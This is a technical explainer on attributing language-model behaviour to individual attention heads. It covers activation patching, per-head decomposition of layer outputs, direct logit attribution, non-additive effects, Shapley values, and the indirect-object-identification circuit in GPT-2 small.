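# Attributing Model Behaviour to Individual Attention Heads Across Many Prompts

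## Attention heads and how patching measures their effect

An attention head is one of the parallel units inside an attention layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network used in almost all current language models. Each head selects earlier words in a text and copies information from them to later positions. A layer may have a dozen heads or many more, and they may do different work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, therefore want to know which heads produce a given behaviour. Their main tool is activation patching, in which they copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another and measure how much the answer changes.

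### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and updates that vector layer by layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components.

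Two kinds of component add to the stream. For each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, mixes the information at those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feedforward layer) transforms the stream at each position without moving information between positions. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

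Because every output is added to the residual stream, the output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum with a term for each head and each MLP layer. A head's term covers only its direct effect, the part that reaches the output without passing through later components. The rest of its effect is hard to predict. As *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains, later MLP layers and the normalisation steps between layers respond non-linearly, so a vector added at layer 5 changes what every later layer adds. Finding a head's total effect therefore requires intervening on the head and running the model.

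### A prompt pair and a way to score it

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". They named the task indirect object identification, since the model has to supply the person who receives the drink. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all. Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the correct name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

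Changing one word gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "John". The original is the clean prompt, the altered version is the corrupted prompt, and together they make a prompt pair. Both are in English, describe a trip to a store, and need a name at the end, so any difference inside the model between the two runs must come from which name appears twice.

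Researchers score a run by its logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". They keep that order for both prompts, so a model that does the task scores above zero on the clean prompt and below zero on the corrupted one. For GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 on uncorrupted sentences.

Probability can distort the size of a component's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used corrupted prompts of the kind described above, on which GPT-2 small gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03. Because probability cannot fall below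 zero, a head that works against the right answer can lower that average by at most 0.03. One such head, already known from Wang and colleagues' study, went undetected when they scored by probability but was detected when they used logit difference. Another advantage of logit difference is that a head which raises the logits of all names equally does not affect it, since the head's contributions to "Mary" and "John" cancel.

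### The three runs

Activation patching takes three passes through the model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt while the researcher stores the output of each component of interest and notes the logit difference.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher notes the logit difference again.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt once more, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with its stored clean value. The model computes everything after that point afresh.

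With LD for logit difference, the effect of the component is

effect = LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)

and dividing by the gap between the two prompts puts it on a common scale:

normalised effect = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

A normalised effect of 0 means the patch left the corrupted behaviour unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a gap of 6. Restoring one head's clean output raises the logit difference from −3 to −0.6, which is an effect of 2.4 and a normalised effect of 2.4/6 = 0.4. Restoring a second head's instead lowers it to −3.9, a normalised effect of −0.15, so this head's clean output makes the model favour "Mary" less.

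A patch can have a large normalised effect without restoring the model's preference for "Mary". If it only disrupts the model's handling of names, so that "Mary" and "John" end up with equal logits, the logit difference is 0 and the normalised effect is 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately before trusting a large score.

The procedure has changed little since. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) runs the same three passes with the same metric, head by head, in models that take images as well as text. The paper contrasts patching with linear probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some fact from the model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

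### Whole layers and single heads

Layer-level patching replaces the entire output of an attention layer, while head-level patching replaces only one head's output and leaves the other heads in the layer as they were. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a typical recent version, in which the patch overwrites one head's output at one token position, just before the matrix that maps it into the residual stream. The patch does not directly edit any other heads, positions or MLP layers, but later components still react to the altered stream, so the score measures the head's total effect and not only its direct one.

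Head scores need not add up to the layer's score. If the other ten heads in the invented example's layer each have a normalised effect of 0.02, the twelve scores sum to 0.45. Patching the whole layer might bring the logit difference to 0.3, a normalised effect of 0.55, because later components respond differently to a joint change than to twelve separate ones. Zhang and Nanda measured a similar gap for MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, where restoring several adjacent layers together typically gave a peak at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of their separate effects. That figure does not carry over to heads in one layer, which do not feed one another as stacked layers do, but in both cases later components respond non-linearly.

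The bigger problem with scoring a whole layer is that its heads can have opposite effects. Wang and colleagues found that head 0 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small (written 10.0, with layers and heads counted from zero) pushes the model towards the right name, while head 10.7 pushes it towards the wrong one. A single score for layer 10 adds these effects together, so a small total could mean either that no head in the layer has an effect or that two strong heads offset each other.

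*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found such extremes in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor by patching each head's output at the last token of the same task. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 had the largest positive scores, and 10.7 had a strongly negative one. The paper labels 10.7 a backup head, while Wang and colleagues class it as a negative head. These are only four of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' account. Zhang and Nanda also missed several of the 26 when they patched one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. They concluded that single-head sweeps are not enough to find them all.

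A sweep can miss some of the heads because of the choice of corrupted prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Mary", as above, alters both the recipient's name and that name's position in the sentence. Exchanging the two names throughout ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to") changes the recipient's name but not its position. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" removes the repetition. Patching with each version reveals the heads that handle whatever has changed, and a head that handles only what the two prompts share scores zero. For example, GPT-2 small has three heads that copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. Zhang and Nanda detected one of them when they altered the second mention of the subject. When they instead altered the two names in the opening clause, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

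A high score also has to be compared with controls, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses two. The first patches the same heads with values from a prompt that follows the same rule but has different tokens. Any recovery that remains must come from something other than the particular tokens. The second patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the set under study. An effect counts as evidence for the chosen heads only if it exceeds the effects in both controls.

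Patching individual heads takes many more runs than patching whole layers. With 500 prompt pairs, the number Zhang and Nanda averaged over, patching each attention layer in GPT-2 small takes 6,000 runs, and patching each head takes 72,000. Larger models have far more heads, and patching each token position separately multiplies the count again. Attribution patching is designed to avoid these runs by estimating all the effects at once from gradients.

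### Which run receives the patch

So far the clean value has gone into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether the clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the clean value is necessary for the behaviour.

The two often do not mirror each other. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a toy network in which components A and B feed into a third component, C, and only C connects to the output.

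| How C works | Patches that restore the behaviour (denoising) | Patches that break it (noising) |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B or C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B or C | C only |

When inputs A and B are both necessary, restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted, so denoising them one at a time does not detect either. Noising them one at a time fails when either input is sufficient, because corrupting one has no effect while the other is intact.

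Real models contain both arrangements. A head that depends on the output of an earlier head resembles the first row, and two heads that do the same job resemble the second. The head with a normalised effect of 0.4 restores 0.4 of the behaviour when its clean value is patched into the corrupted run. Patching its corrupted value into the clean run might lower the logit difference only from 3 to 1.8, a loss of 0.2 on the same scale. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that another head supplies the same information. Another is self-repair, in which later components change their output and make up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the measured effect was only about 30 per cent of its real size.

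In denoising, the clean output of a late head already contains the results of all the earlier clean components that fed it. Restoring that head alone can therefore bring back the whole behaviour, and the score doesn't measure how much the earlier heads contributed.

### Ablation

Ablation starts from the clean run alone and removes a component's contribution. The result depends on what goes in its place.

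Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero to test how the model behaves without its contribution. But a head's output may include a constant part that later components rely on in every sentence. Zeroing the output can therefore disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to Mary and John, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps what is constant across the set, for example that the head writes a name, and loses what varies, such as which name. Mean ablation thus tests whether the behaviour depends on the varying part, and the choice of reference set determines what counts as varying. In their ordinary sentences one name always appears twice, so an average over them would have preserved information about the repetition, which the model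 needs. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead, separately for each template (a fixed sentence frame with slots for names, places and objects) to keep the grammar constant. Even so, the average may be an activation that the head never produces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this objection with points on a circle, whose average lies at the centre, where there are no points.

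Resampling ablation avoids this by inserting the head's actual output from another prompt of the same task. It tests whether the behaviour depends on which of the two prompts the head processed. When the other prompt is the corrupted half of a pair, resampling ablation and noising are the same operation. The method requires a suitable second prompt, which is easy to write for the Mary and John example but much harder for open-ended text. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between paired prompts over zero or mean ablation in most situations, because the pair determines exactly which difference the experiment traces.

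### Circuits

Heads rarely act alone, and researchers usually want to know how the important ones interact. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each node to any later node that reads its output. Every later layer can read what a node adds to the residual stream, so an edge can skip any number of layers, and even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Researchers score nodes with activation patching and edges with path patching, which changes a node's output only along chosen edges.

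A circuit is a part of this graph that carries out some behaviour. Wang and colleagues test a circuit by ablating every node outside it and checking whether the model can still do the task. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains. Bayat Makou and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse set of components or connections that recovers a substantial part of the model's performance under a stated intervention and measure. This is more accurate than calling a circuit "the mechanism", because zero, mean and resampling ablation can yield different circuits for the same task in the same model, and a circuit that passes the test need not be the smallest that would.

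Every score described here also applies only to the prompts that produced it. Head 10.7 lowers the model's preference for the correct name in sentences about people handing things to each other, but patching on those sentences can't show what the head does in a legal contract. A researcher who has found that an attention layer matters still has three questions to answer: how to split the layer's result into the contributions of its heads, what computation and statistical care this requires over many prompts rather than a few, and what the answer adds to knowing that the layer matters.

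## How an attention layer's output is split into heads

Standard transformer code joins the results of an attention layer's heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single matrix to get the layer's output, so it never computes each head's output separately. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to each head adding its own vector to the residual stream, which means a researcher can split the layer's output into heads exactly. The effects of those vectors on the model's answer are harder to split, because later layers respond to all of them jointly.

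### The sum over heads

At each token position, head h produces a short vector r_h, its result vector. The code stacks the result vectors of all H heads end to end and multiplies the stack by the output matrix W. The first few columns of W only ever multiply r_1, the next few only r_2, and so on. W therefore divides into one block of columns per head:

W [r_1, r_2, …, r_H] + b = W_1 r_1 + W_2 r_2 + … + W_H r_H + b

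Each term W_h r_h has the same dimension as the residual stream. The last term, b, is a constant bias vector that belongs to no head.

Take a layer with two heads, result vectors of two numbers and a residual stream of three. Let r_1 = (1, 2) and r_2 = (3, −1), and let the blocks be

W_1 with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)

W_2 with rows (2, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0)

Head 1 then writes (1, 2, 3) and head 2 writes (5, −1, −3), which add up to (6, 1, 0). The code gets the same result by multiplying the stack (1, 2, 3, −1) by each of the full rows (1, 0, 2, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1, 0). With a bias of (0, 0, 1), the layer's output is (6, 1, 1). The third coordinate comes only from the bias, because the heads write 3 and −3 there, which cancel.

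The bias is the same for every prompt, so it cancels when a researcher compares a clean run with a corrupted one. It matters only when contributions have to add up to a total. GPT-2 has this bias and Llama-3.1-8B doesn't.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) derives the same sum in an appendix and describes the head outputs as independent and additive. "Independent" here means only that no head takes the output of another head in its own layer as input. All heads in a layer receive the same residual stream, so their outputs can still be closely correlated across prompts.

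### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head has two separable jobs, computing where to attend and what to copy. For the first, it computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including that one. A softmax over the dot products of the query with the keys gives the attention weights. For the second, the head computes a value vector at each of these positions. Its result vector is the average of the values, weighted by attention. The head multiplies this vector by its block of the output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

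Elhage and colleagues call these the query-key and output-value circuits. They justify treating them separately by imagining that a researcher runs an attention-only model twice, recording every attention weight on the first run and fixing the weights at those values on the second. If we ignore normalisation, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so the model's only non-linearity is in how it computes the attention weights.

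The division also limits what one head can do. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the current word ("in" or "at") affects how strongly the head attends to "keep", but not which next words become more likely when it copies "keep". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in one-layer models.

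Patching can target either job. A researcher can insert clean attention weights and leave the values corrupted, so that any recovery comes from where the head attends, or insert clean values and leave the weights corrupted, so that any recovery comes from what the head copies. Which of these can have an effect depends on the prompt pair. In the Mary and John sentence, suppose the corrupted prompt changes only the second "John" to "Mary". Later text doesn't affect earlier positions, so the keys and values for both names in the opening clause are identical in the two runs. Patching those values therefore has no effect, and a head that copies a name from that clause to the end of the sentence can differ between the runs only through its query. A pair that replaces the opening names with new ones would change the values as well.

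Attention weights alone do not show that a head matters. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers and has three heads in each layer. It measured how spread out each head's attention was, on a scale from 0 for a single target to 1 for an even spread. On a task where the model had to compute a × b + c, two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, at about 0.22. Ablating one had the largest effect of any head in the network, while ablating the other had almost none.

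### Direct logit attribution

The sum over heads gives a quick estimate of what each head contributes to an answer. The model computes the logit for "Mary" as the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for "Mary", and likewise for "John". The logit difference is the dot product of the stream with a single direction, d, which is the "Mary" vector minus the "John" vector. Since the stream is a sum of component outputs, the logit difference is the sum of those outputs' dot products with d.

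One step gets in the way. Before the final matrix, the model normalises the stream by dividing it by a measure of its own size, which depends on every component. Direct logit attribution fixes this scale, s, at the value it had in the run under study:

direct contribution of head h = d · (W_h r_h) / s

The other parts of normalisation, such as learned weights for each coordinate, are linear and can go into d. In the two-head example, let d = (1, 0, −1) and s = 2. Head 1 contributes (1 − 3)/2 = −1, head 2 contributes (5 + 3)/2 = 4 and the bias contributes −0.5. The layer's direct contribution is their sum, 2.5.

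One ordinary run, without patching, gives the contributions of all heads. Each contribution can be split further by position, because a head's result vector is a weighted sum over earlier positions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to compare how much two stretches of a prompt contribute to the next token through each head. The paper's formula omits normalisation. This doesn't change the ranking of heads on one prompt, because the scale s divides all their contributions equally, but it makes contributions from different prompts hard to compare.

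Direct logit attribution misses everything a head does through later layers. The omission is easy to see in a simplified model that Ferrando and colleagues expand, which has one head in each of two layers. Suppose the stream starts at 1, the first head adds 0.5 times what it reads, and the second adds 2 times what it reads. The first head adds 0.5, the second reads 1.5 and adds 3, and the total is 4.5. Direct logit attribution gives the first head 0.5 and the second 3, but 1 of those 3 comes from the second head doubling the 0.5 that the first head wrote. Setting the first head's output to zero lowers the total to 3, a loss of 1.5, which is three times the head's direct contribution.

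Heads that only affect where later heads attend can be missed entirely. For example, an early head might mark that a name has appeared twice but write nothing along d, so its direct contribution is zero even if every later head relies on the mark. Holding the scale s fixed also ignores that a head with a very large output increases s, which shrinks the contributions of all other components.

### Intervening before or after the output matrix

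A researcher can patch either the result vector r_h, before multiplication by the output matrix, or the wider vector W_h r_h, after it. Because W_h is the same in both runs, the two interventions have the same effect, apart from rounding. The same holds for zero ablation and mean ablation, because W_h maps zero to zero and the average of r_h to the average of W_h r_h.

After the output matrix, standard code holds only the sum of the heads' contributions, so a patch there replaces the output of every head in the layer. Gupta and colleagues therefore patched single heads just before the matrix. When they patched one position after it, the effect combined all three heads.

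Storage differs too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, gives the 8-billion-parameter version 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. According to the configuration of Llama-3.1-8B listed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), a result vector has 128 numbers, in a format that takes two bytes each. Storing all heads for one token therefore takes

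after the matrix: 32 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 8,388,608 bytes, about 8 MB

before the matrix: 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KB

For a thousand prompts of 20 tokens, the vectors take up about 168 GB after multiplication by W_h and 5.2 GB before it. Storing the smaller vectors loses no information, because multiplying them by W_h recovers the larger ones. Direct logit attribution doesn't need the larger vectors, because a researcher can compute the product of d and W_h, a vector of 128 numbers, once per head and take its dot product with each stored result vector.

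### Architectures that complicate the split

In GPT-2, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Most newer models share some keys and values between heads to save memory, because a model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text.

Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention. Meta's report lists 32 attention heads but only 8 key-value heads, so each group of four heads shares keys and values but has separate queries. *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026) shows that the output of such a layer is still a sum over 32 heads, each with its own attention weights and its own block of the output matrix. Patching a result vector therefore works as before. Patching a key or value changes four heads, unless the researcher first makes a separate copy for each head and alters only one. Interventions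 on a model's weights have the same problem. *Weight Patching* (2026), which copies parameters between two versions of a model, found it simpler to isolate a head in Llama-2-13B, where every head has its own keys and values, than in Llama-3.1-8B.

Some models change the result vector before it reaches the output matrix. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that multiplies each number in this vector by a gate. The layer's output is still a sum over heads, provided that "the head's output" means the vector after the gate. If a researcher patches values before the gate, the receiving run's gate rescales them.

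Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, normalises both the input and the output of each attention layer, according to its technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). Google's *Gemma explained* also notes the additional normalisation, and its printout of the attention module shows an output matrix without a bias. The model therefore adds up the heads' outputs and then divides the total by its root mean square, a measure of its size. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes this as a sum over heads in which every term has the same divisor, which depends on all the heads.

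In the earlier example without a bias, the two heads add up to (6, 1, 0), whose root mean square is 3.51. Head 1 wrote 3 in the third coordinate, which becomes 0.85 after the division. If a researcher sets head 2 to zero, the sum is (1, 2, 3), the root mean square falls to 2.16 and head 1's 3 becomes 1.39. Head 1's contribution rises by 63 per cent although its output hasn't changed. Patching one head in Gemma 2 therefore changes the contributions of the other heads in the layer, before any later layer has responded. Direct logit attribution has to hold this divisor fixed, as well as the one in the final normalisation. It also has to stop before the model's last step, a non-linear function that squeezes every logit into the range from −30 to 30.

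The open model DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the model compresses the keys and values at each position into one short vector, the latent, and expands it again with separate matrices for keys and values. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026) states that all heads share this latent, so patching it changes every head in the layer. Patching one head's key or value requires the expanded vectors, which may not exist when the model runs. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that the expansion matrices can be merged into neighbouring ones so that the program never computes individual keys and values. The output matrix still has a block for each head, so the layer's output is still a sum over heads.

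*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and adds its output back with another set of weights, while a matrix mixes the streams from one layer to the next. The model computes all these weights from the input. A layer's direct contribution to the logits therefore depends on every later mixing matrix, so direct logit attribution has to hold those matrices fixed too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which some layers reuse an earlier layer's keys and values for distant text, although each layer keeps its own queries. Patching one shared entry can therefore affect heads in several layers at once.

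### Why patching effects need not add up

Even in GPT-2, where the outputs add exactly, patching effects may not. Suppose heads A and B in one layer each write 1 to the residual stream on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The next MLP layer reads the sum, a + b, and sets the logit difference. In one model both heads are necessary:

logit difference = 4 × max(0, a + b − 1)

In another, either head is sufficient:

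logit difference = 4 × min(1, a + b)

Both models have a logit difference of 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table gives the recovery from denoising and the loss from noising.

| Model | Direction | A alone | B alone | Sum of A and B | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads necessary | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both heads necessary | Noising | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
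| Either head sufficient | Denoising | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Either head sufficient | Noising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In every row, the sum of the single-head effects is off by the full size of the layer's effect. For example, a researcher who noised the first model would count the same 4 twice.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the general rule. For any component, the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term:

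interaction = LD(clean) − LD(denoised) − LD(noised) + LD(corrupted)

For head A, the interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4 when both heads are necessary and 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 when either is sufficient. The interaction is positive when the rest of the model, if clean, amplifies the head's effect, and negative when it makes the head partly redundant. It is zero if everything after the head responds linearly. Otherwise, its size depends on how nonlinear the later layers are and how much the change of prompt alters the outputs of the head and of the components that bypass it.

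Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the denoising and noising effects of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs from the Mary and John task. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names. Head 9.9 had the largest denoising effect, 2.58, but an interaction of −2.28 reduced its noising effect to 0.29, the twelfth largest. Self-repair can produce this gap between the two effects. Head 5.5, which helps to detect the repeated name, ranked nineteenth by denoising, with an effect of 0.02, but second by noising, because its output is of little use unless later heads also receive clean input.

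Across all 144 heads, the rank correlation between the two directions was 0.51, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It rose to 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, and was as low as 0.15 for the three-name prompts in GPT-2 medium, a larger model. More similar prompts thus give more consistent scores, but they can cause heads to be missed. With swapped names, head 5.5 and three others of its type would drop out of the top 26.

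Groups of heads also interact. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered it by 4.75. Corrupting all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. This is because corrupting the other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.08 when the circuit was also corrupted. Corrupting the same 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so no single score for them could describe both cases.

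These figures combine heads from different layers, where an earlier head's output can affect a later head's input. The effects of heads in the same layer may come closer to adding up because those heads can't affect each other's inputs, though the table shows that one later MLP layer is enough to keep the effects from adding up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also warn against testing methods only on artificial transformers compiled from short programs. In 99 of 129 such models, the interactions were practically zero because each operation reads only the variables it needs.

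To check directly whether the heads' effects add up to the layer's effect, a researcher can patch each of the 32 heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then the whole layer, in both directions. This takes only 66 patched runs per prompt pair. If the sum of the heads' effects differs from the layer's effect, the heads interact. They may still interact if the two match, since positive and negative interactions can cancel.

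### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a layer's effect among its heads so that the shares always sum to the total. They come from game theory, where they divide a reward among players who earned it together. A researcher starts from the corrupted run, restores the heads one at a time, and records how much each adds to the effect. A head's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders.

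In a model where heads A and B are both necessary, the first head added contributes 0 and the second contributes 4. In a model where either head is sufficient, the first contributes 4 and the second contributes 0. Averaged over the two orders, each head's share is 2 in both models, and the shares add up to the layer's effect of 4. Because the shares are identical, a researcher also needs the single-head effects to tell whether both heads are necessary or either is sufficient.

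With n heads, the formula is

φ_h = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C with h) − v(C)]

where C runs over every set of heads that leaves out h, |C| is the number of heads in the set and v is the logit difference with only that set restored. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the heads in C come before h. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) gives an equivalent description: a head's Shapley value is its effect alone plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In the example, the interaction of 4 or −4 gives each head 2 or −2 on top of a single-head effect of 0 or 4. The paper tested whether single-component effects added up in models trained on gene activity in cells. They failed to in 10 of 16 comparisons, and the median lower bound on the discrepancy was 0.725 of the total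 effect.

The number of runs needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with every head. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 2^32 possible sets of heads, so exact values would take about 4.3 billion runs for a single prompt pair. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a figure of 32 × 2^32 for 32 whole layers, which counts the same sets of layers again for each layer. For all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the number of sets has 44 digits.

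Exact values are practical to compute only when there are few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) computes them inside a single head, treating the head's queries, keys and values as the three players. Eight combinations of clean and corrupted inputs are then enough to divide the head's effect between where it attends and what it copies.

To score whole sets of heads, researchers sample random orders in which to remove them. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) did this to find heads that harm multilingual models. To save computation, it stopped removing heads from a sampled order once fewer than half remained, and stopped sampling a head once its estimate was precise enough. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the same method to two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each. For each of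 67 grammatical constructions, they scored heads by their contribution to the model's accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. Ablating just the ten highest-scoring heads for a construction lowered accuracy considerably.

Both shortcuts affect what the scores mean. Skipping the small sets gives more weight to cases where most of the model is intact, which brings the average closer to ordinary ablation. Fekete and Bjerva stopped sampling a head once they were 90 per cent confident whether its value was positive or negative, so the sign of a score is more certain than its size. Sampling also still takes a lot of computation, since a layer of 32 heads with 200 random orders needs up to 6,400 runs per prompt pair, compared with 32 for patching each head once.

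## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, mapped head by head

Wang and colleagues scored the heads of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, traced which heads depend on which others, and proposed a role for each. Other researchers have been re-testing their map since 2022, and it remains the standard example of what researchers can learn by studying individual heads.

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates, most of them about two people who go somewhere and exchange something. The opening names can come in either order, which makes 30 sentence frames. They filled the slots from 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects. Every filler is a single token, so positions line up across prompts. The corrupted prompts keep the template but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink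 to". No name repeats, so no single answer is right. They averaged each patching effect over more than 200 prompt pairs. The names and nouns vary widely across these pairs, but the wording varies very little, and averaging over both name orders can hide differences between the two orders.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component. Path patching changes only what one head (the sender) passes to a chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value of a later head. It takes five steps:

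1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store all the heads' outputs from both runs.
2. Prepare another run on the clean prompt. Give the sender its corrupted output and hold every other head at its clean output.
3. Start this run and let the MLP layers and normalisation steps respond to the change.
4. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run, for example the query vector of head 9.9.
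5. Run the clean prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Everything after it responds normally. The change in logit difference is the effect of the path.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any influence that passes through a third head. Influence through MLP layers still counts, so a "direct" effect here is broader than in direct logit attribution, which excludes them. This form of path patching is a kind of noising.

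### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues began with the final residual stream as the receiver. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops in logit difference, while corrupting 10.7 and 11.10 caused large increases. They called the first three heads "name movers". From the last word, "to", these heads attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit.

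To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the early-layer residual stream at a name's position and computed what each head would write if it attended only there. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time for the name movers, and less than 20 per cent for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. They speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty during training when it is wrong.

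To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", Wang and colleagues took the name movers' queries as the receiver. Four earlier heads stood out: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads attend from the token "to" to the second "John". Corrupting all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues named the four heads "S-inhibition heads" because they inhibit attention to the subject, "John".

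The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences with different names, different name positions or both. The resulting logit difference was close to

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if its signal is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 if the name is unrelated. Reversing only the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. Both signals matter, but position matters more.

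The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Using the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, Wang and colleagues found four such heads, all active at the second "John". Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John". The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after it. These are induction heads, a type already known for continuing repeated sequences. Wang and colleagues then used the S-inhibition heads' keys as the receiver and found three more heads, with less distinct attention patterns. Finally, they used the induction heads' keys and found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token.

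In the original example, where John is the one giving the drink, each class has its own job:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before it is "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and strengthen the position signal |
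| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", copy the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from the first "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
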